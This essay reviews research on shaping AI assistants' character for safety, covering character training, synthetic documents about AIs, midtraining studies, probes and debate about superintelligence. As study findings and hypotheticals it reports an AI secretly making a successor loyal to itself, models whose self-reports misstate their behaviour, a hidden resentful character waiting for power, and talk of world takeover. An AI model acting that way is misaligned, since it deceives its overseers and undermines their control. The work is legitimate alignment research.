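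Random assignment lets the John and Sam experiment answer Rubin in a way most studies can't. A program can do the training, keep both coin tosses hidden, and show the researcher only the choices of instrument. She then makes every decision about exclusions and scoring before she sees the tosses. If the habit training has no effect on taste, the tosses are independent of everything she has seen, so the chance of a match in each run stays at 0.5 whatever she decides. If she discards two faulty runs, she recalculates the bar for the remaining 18, where requiring at least 14 matches gives a false-pass rate of 0.015. For the comparison with the association control, she also must not know which runs are controls.

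Sealed tosses don't help if the researcher discovers a flaw after opening them. She can then treat the 20 runs as a pilot, revise the plan and do 20 more with no further changes. Rubin accepts that a strict plan works where testers know their conditions well, as in industrial quality control. A laboratory that makes its own stories and trains its own models is closer to that situation than a hospital running a clinical trial is.

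## What the evidence supports in character-based alignment

Developers already try to make AI assistants safer by shaping their character. A trial can show whether such a method works by comparing it with plain training on the desired behaviour, but success would not establish that the method works because the model represents a character.

Suppose a bank trains an assistant to keep account details private, and the assistant passes all the bank's tests. If the training gave it a discreet character, it should also keep quiet about a colleague's illness, but if it only learned to withhold account details, it may tell anyone who asks. The training works in both cases, but in the second the bank has less reason to rely on it in new situations.

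### Training from a written character

Anthropic sets out the character it wants Claude to have in Claude's constitution. Marks and colleagues describe the document as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant, which post-training then draws out. Anthropic has not published its full training procedure, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) says the company uses Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites answers to fit written principles.

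Maiya and colleagues built the first open version of character training. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. They then trained three small open models in three steps:

1. A larger model answers a set of prompts with the character's statements in view, and the small model answers the same prompts without them.
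2. The researchers train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
3. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers train it on these.

To test how firmly training had established the character, the researchers had the original model write a first reply in its ordinary voice. The trained model then continued after the prompt "Tell me more", and a classifier tried to identify the character from that continuation. The classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 for the fully trained Llama 3.1 8B and 0.79 for a version trained without the third step.

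So the third step helps a model stay in character, but perhaps only because the ten-turn self-conversations gave it practice beyond the first reply. The classifier may also be detecting little more than writing style. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style.

Maiya and colleagues also measured which of about 150 traits each model preferred to show. Training on the loving character raised the average rank correlation between the three models' preferences from 0.44 to 0.87. But all three had learned from the same larger model, so they would probably have become more alike even if none represented a character.

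Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared character training with direct training on the behaviour. They wanted models to dislike gambling with money and other resources, because a badly motivated AI that dislikes gambles might accept payment for cooperating instead of risking a rebellion. Their target was an agent that values x dollars at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

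This agent values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it would take a sure $39 instead but not a sure $37. It isn't timid, and prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

The researchers put a description of this character in a model's prompt, then trained a copy without the description to respond in the same way to 960 open-ended situations. None of these situations was a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities. The researchers trained the comparison models directly on such menus, then tested all the models on altered tasks, for example with "likely" in place of a number, or with the decision placed inside a longer piece of work.

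The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the directly trained versions. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well as character training or better.

The Qwen result is impressive but hard to interpret. The researchers tried twelve descriptions, and these figures are for the best one. The directly trained models had also learned a rigid template, which they often kept using without the menu, staking the whole budget on the gamble. The character-trained models had practised on varied situations, which could explain the difference even if they learned no character. Qwen also absorbed the character much less fully than Gemma did on the original menus, the opposite of what we would expect if the character produced the advantage. A model trained on the same 960 situations, with the right choices but no description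 of a character, would be a fairer comparison.

Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than conditional procedures in all four models. Dhoot and colleagues point out that PSM can explain this, since such a statement is evidence about a character. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, although nobody had trained them to. Bundling could explain this, but PSM did not clearly predict it, because a cautious person might take the money now in case the future goes badly, or wait because patience is prudent.

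In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for bundling more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to handle one narrow kind of harmful request, using answers that another model had revised to fit an ethical theory. The model also became safer on kinds of request that the researchers had filtered out of its training data. A general habit of refusing could explain this result. A more specific result is that a model trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based ones. However, the revised answers may have contained the theory's vocabulary. Removing that vocabulary while keeping the decisions would show whether the model had learned more than the theory's wording.

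### Role models in the training text

Marks and colleagues recommend training models on stories and other descriptions of admirable AIs, to give them better examples to imitate. Early in post-training, the network learns that the Assistant is an AI. Under the persona selection model (PSM), it then draws on the AIs in its training text, many of which are villains like HAL 9000. Marks and colleagues report that assistants at this stage sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips. They think these examples matter most for traits that human characters rarely need, such as being comfortable with being switched off.

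They cite Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, who trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different texts. About 1% of the text for some models consisted of synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, or badly, in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked what an AI would do in such situations. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. These are the rates at which the models chose the bad option:

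| Training text | Base model, scenarios covered by the documents | Base model, other scenarios | Finished assistant, covered scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

All the models went through the same post-training, so this is good evidence that adding documents about well-behaved AIs works, at least on questions of this type. (The researchers trained only one model on each text, because each cost about $35,000.)

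The third row does not fit the summary by Marks and colleagues, who write that adding descriptions of malign AIs made the finished assistant more malign. When Tice and colleagues added such descriptions throughout pretraining, the finished assistant chose the bad option less often than the ordinary assistant did. The rate rose only when they added the descriptions near the end, when it reached about 45%. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

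Stories worked much less well than documents about specific scenarios. In one version, the researchers rewrote public-domain fiction, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. Tice and colleagues think the difference may be mainly because the scenario documents resembled the test questions. They also mention that many of the words in stories describe plot and scenery, and that a model this small may be unable to apply a story's lesson to a high-stakes decision.

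The other measurements give the persona explanation little support. The documents barely changed the Big Five traits and did not prevent emergent misalignment. The models may simply have learned which kind of answer usually appears in text about AI safety. Putting the same questions to a human official would help check this. If the documents changed the official's answers as much as the AI's, they would not have created a specifically AI role model.

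*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserts short first-person reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Starting this at the beginning of pretraining instead of near the end improved results on a moral dilemma test by about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in a larger one. The late start was at least as good for resisting jailbreaks.

The benefits shrank when post-training used ordinary answers instead of answers in the persona's style. The same generator wrote both the reflections and the answers in the persona's style, so the benefits may come from any close similarity between the two training stages.

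### How little it takes to undo the training

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests whether motives learned from documents survive later training. The models in the study assign ships' crews to trade routes. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All were then trained on 8,192 decisions in which both motives favoured the same crew.

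When the motives later conflicted, the largest charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the decisions, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time, although it had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter.

This is a serious problem for the method, but not for PSM. The unchanged decisions provide no evidence about which motive the dispatcher has. If a charter-follower would break the rules for profit one time in ten, and a profit-seeker always would, three decisions to break the rules shift the odds toward profit-seeking by a factor of 1,000. So Bayes' rule also predicts a collapse. It fits the opposite experiment less well, since 164 pro-charter decisions reduced profit-seeking only from 92% to 46%.

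Baines and colleagues also left two of the seven rules out of the later training. A model that had taken on the character of a charter-follower should have obeyed them anyway. The model trained on documents about the charter obeyed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without those documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers removed examples of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. Training on the documents therefore affected behaviour that later training never demonstrated, but too weakly for a developer to rely on.

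### What each approach needs to be true

PSM also makes Marks and colleagues somewhat optimistic about auditing, which here means inspecting a model's activations for dangerous traits. They expect those traits to be familiar ones such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They expect the network to represent the Assistant's deceit much as it represents deceit in novels, so researchers would have plenty of examples to learn from. They also expect this representation to be active while the model misbehaves, so that a probe can detect it. Anthropic already monitors probes for traits like deception before it releases a model.

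The first expectation is the most optimistic because it depends on completeness. If a model misleads users by switching to a character who doesn't know the truth, a probe for deceit may not detect it. The other two expectations depend mostly on decodability and inheritance, which are better supported.

Asking the model about itself is easier, but the results from Baines and colleagues give clear reason not to rely on it. The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time discussed and endorsed it about equally in ordinary chat. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning, often brought up the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the profitable crew. Similarly, the models with inverted personas call themselves aligned but give harmful answers.

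For each approach, the table lists the claims that must be true if the approach works for the reason the persona view gives. An approach may also work for another reason.

| Approach | Evidence that it works | Claims it needs | How severely researchers have tested those claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution and character training | Good for the trained traits, mixed for new rules and formats | Causation, bundling | Causation: well against random directions, poorly against general harmfulness. Bundling: weakly |
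| Well-behaved AIs in the training text | Good on scenarios like those in the documents, poor for stories | Inheritance, bundling | Inheritance: moderately, since steering carries over between base and finished models. Bundling: weakly |
| Inoculation prompting | Good in ordinary use, but cues can bring the misalignment back | Bundling | Weakly, and a learned cue explains some results better |
| Activation capping | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to jailbreaks in two models | Decodability, causation | Moderately, though a professional tone might explain part of the effect |
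| Trait monitoring | Good on some data sets, near chance on others | Decodability, plus completeness if it is to catch every danger | Decodability: severely in a few cases, with mixed results. Completeness: hardly at all |
| Self-report checks | Poor | Prediction, with self-descriptions as the guide | Severely, and self-descriptions mostly failed |

Activation capping depends least on the persona view. It can reduce harm even if the direction it uses represents only a sober way of speaking, so a developer who has measured the reduction can use it without knowing what the direction represents. Character training depends more on the persona view, because its main appeal is good behaviour in situations that the training didn't cover. Such generalisation depends on bundling, one of the least severely tested of the six claims.

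### Can a character outgrow its sources?

The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* assumes that PSM is roughly true but argues that it will still fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to the essay, a network can portray a kind human because it has read about many of them, but it has never read anything by a real superintelligence. To produce one, developers will train the model heavily by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming and mathematics. The model will then face choices that no character in its training text could have understood, and it will have to extend the Assistant's values to cover them. People who became far more intelligent would also have to extend their values, but they would do so by a different process. The essay argues that there is no reason to expect the two processes to arrive at the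 same values, and that even a small difference would be disastrous.

In the discussion of *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, one reader replies that fiction contains good superintelligences, such as the kind and humorous machines in Iain Banks's Culture novels. The essay's author answers that the novels contain only what a human writer imagined. Whatever reinforcement learning builds to make a model superintelligent may be unrelated to the part of the network that imitates Banks.

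The commenter Fiora argues that training will not reach a point where the model suddenly has to guess what a superintelligence would do, and that the motives developers have reinforced all along will mostly persist. Fiora worries more about a character that resents its work and hides this until it is powerful. Rewarding relentless focus might also make the Assistant more like the paperclip-making AIs of fiction, so Fiora suggests alternating such training with character training.

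One reader suggests avoiding the problem. Developers would need only to produce trustworthy AI safety researchers of human ability, a kind of character the training text contains, and leave superintelligence to them. Another reader points out that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either. That is a fair point about the comparison with humans, but it does not make the AI safer.

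Fiora and the author disagree partly about whether character survives heavy reinforcement learning, which researchers can now test. One reader proposes comparing a DeepSeek model's values before and after its training on reasoning problems. Baines and colleagues have done something similar on a small scale. Training on written examples of decisions that favoured neither motive left their charter model 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter than a control model. After reinforcement learning on such decisions, the gap was only 8 points. This is some evidence against persistence, though the model learned the motive only from documents and had no character training.

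Researchers could also reproduce the whole problem on a small scale by training a model on text about chess in which every kind player is a beginner and the experts show no particular character. They would give the Assistant the character of a kind player, use reinforcement learning to make it play better than anyone in the text, and then check whether its remarks to opponents stayed kind. As a control, they would train a second model the same way but include kind experts in its text. The result would support the essay if only the first model became unkind, and Fiora if both stayed kind.

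No experiment on present models can show whether a superintelligence would have the values humans would endorse after long reflection, because nobody knows what those values are. Even if the chess experiment had a good result, we would have to extrapolate a long way from kindness at chess to good decisions about questions humans cannot follow.

### A severe trial of character training

None of these studies tests a trait that the developers never trained, in a situation unlike the training, against a control that receives the same behavioural training without the character. A trial that did all three could use two characters who would behave alike in training but differently afterwards, such as a ship's captain and a court clerk. Both are careful about facts, but when other people disagree, a captain would probably decide, while a clerk would record both opinions and wait.

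1. The researchers write documents that give the Assistant the temperament of one character or the other. The documents never mention disagreements or giving orders.
2. They fine-tune every model on the same conversations, word for word, in which the Assistant checks facts.
3. They make each model an agent on a software project. Two colleagues give it conflicting instructions while the manager is away, and it can follow one of them or note the conflict and wait.

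Four groups of models are needed:

| Group | Documents before fine-tuning | Prediction if the model represents the character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captain | The Assistant has a captain's temperament | Decides more often |
| Clerk | The Assistant has a clerk's temperament | Waits more often |
| Plain training | How to check facts, with no character | Falls between the two |
| Captain as user | The Assistant checks facts for a captain | Behaves like the plain-training group |

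A developer who wants agents that wait can compare the clerk group with the plain-training group to see whether describing a character helps. The other groups test the reason for any effect. Neither waiting nor acting decisively is simply harmful, so a general tendency toward good or bad behaviour should affect the captain and clerk groups equally. If the word "captain" merely makes decisive text more likely, the group that works for a captain should also become decisive.

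One pair of characters could give the predicted result by luck, so the researchers need about twelve different pairs. For each pair, people who have read only the documents predict which character will show the untrained trait more. If the documents have no effect, each prediction has a 50% chance of being right, and the probability that at least 10 of 12 are right is 0.019. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, that probability is 0.89.

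The researchers can then repeat the test after fine-tuning the clerk models on a few conversations in which the Assistant makes a decision that belongs to someone else. Baines and colleagues needed only 164 conflicting examples to reverse a motive. A developer would want to know how many it takes here, because real post-training data probably contain some examples that don't fit the intended character.
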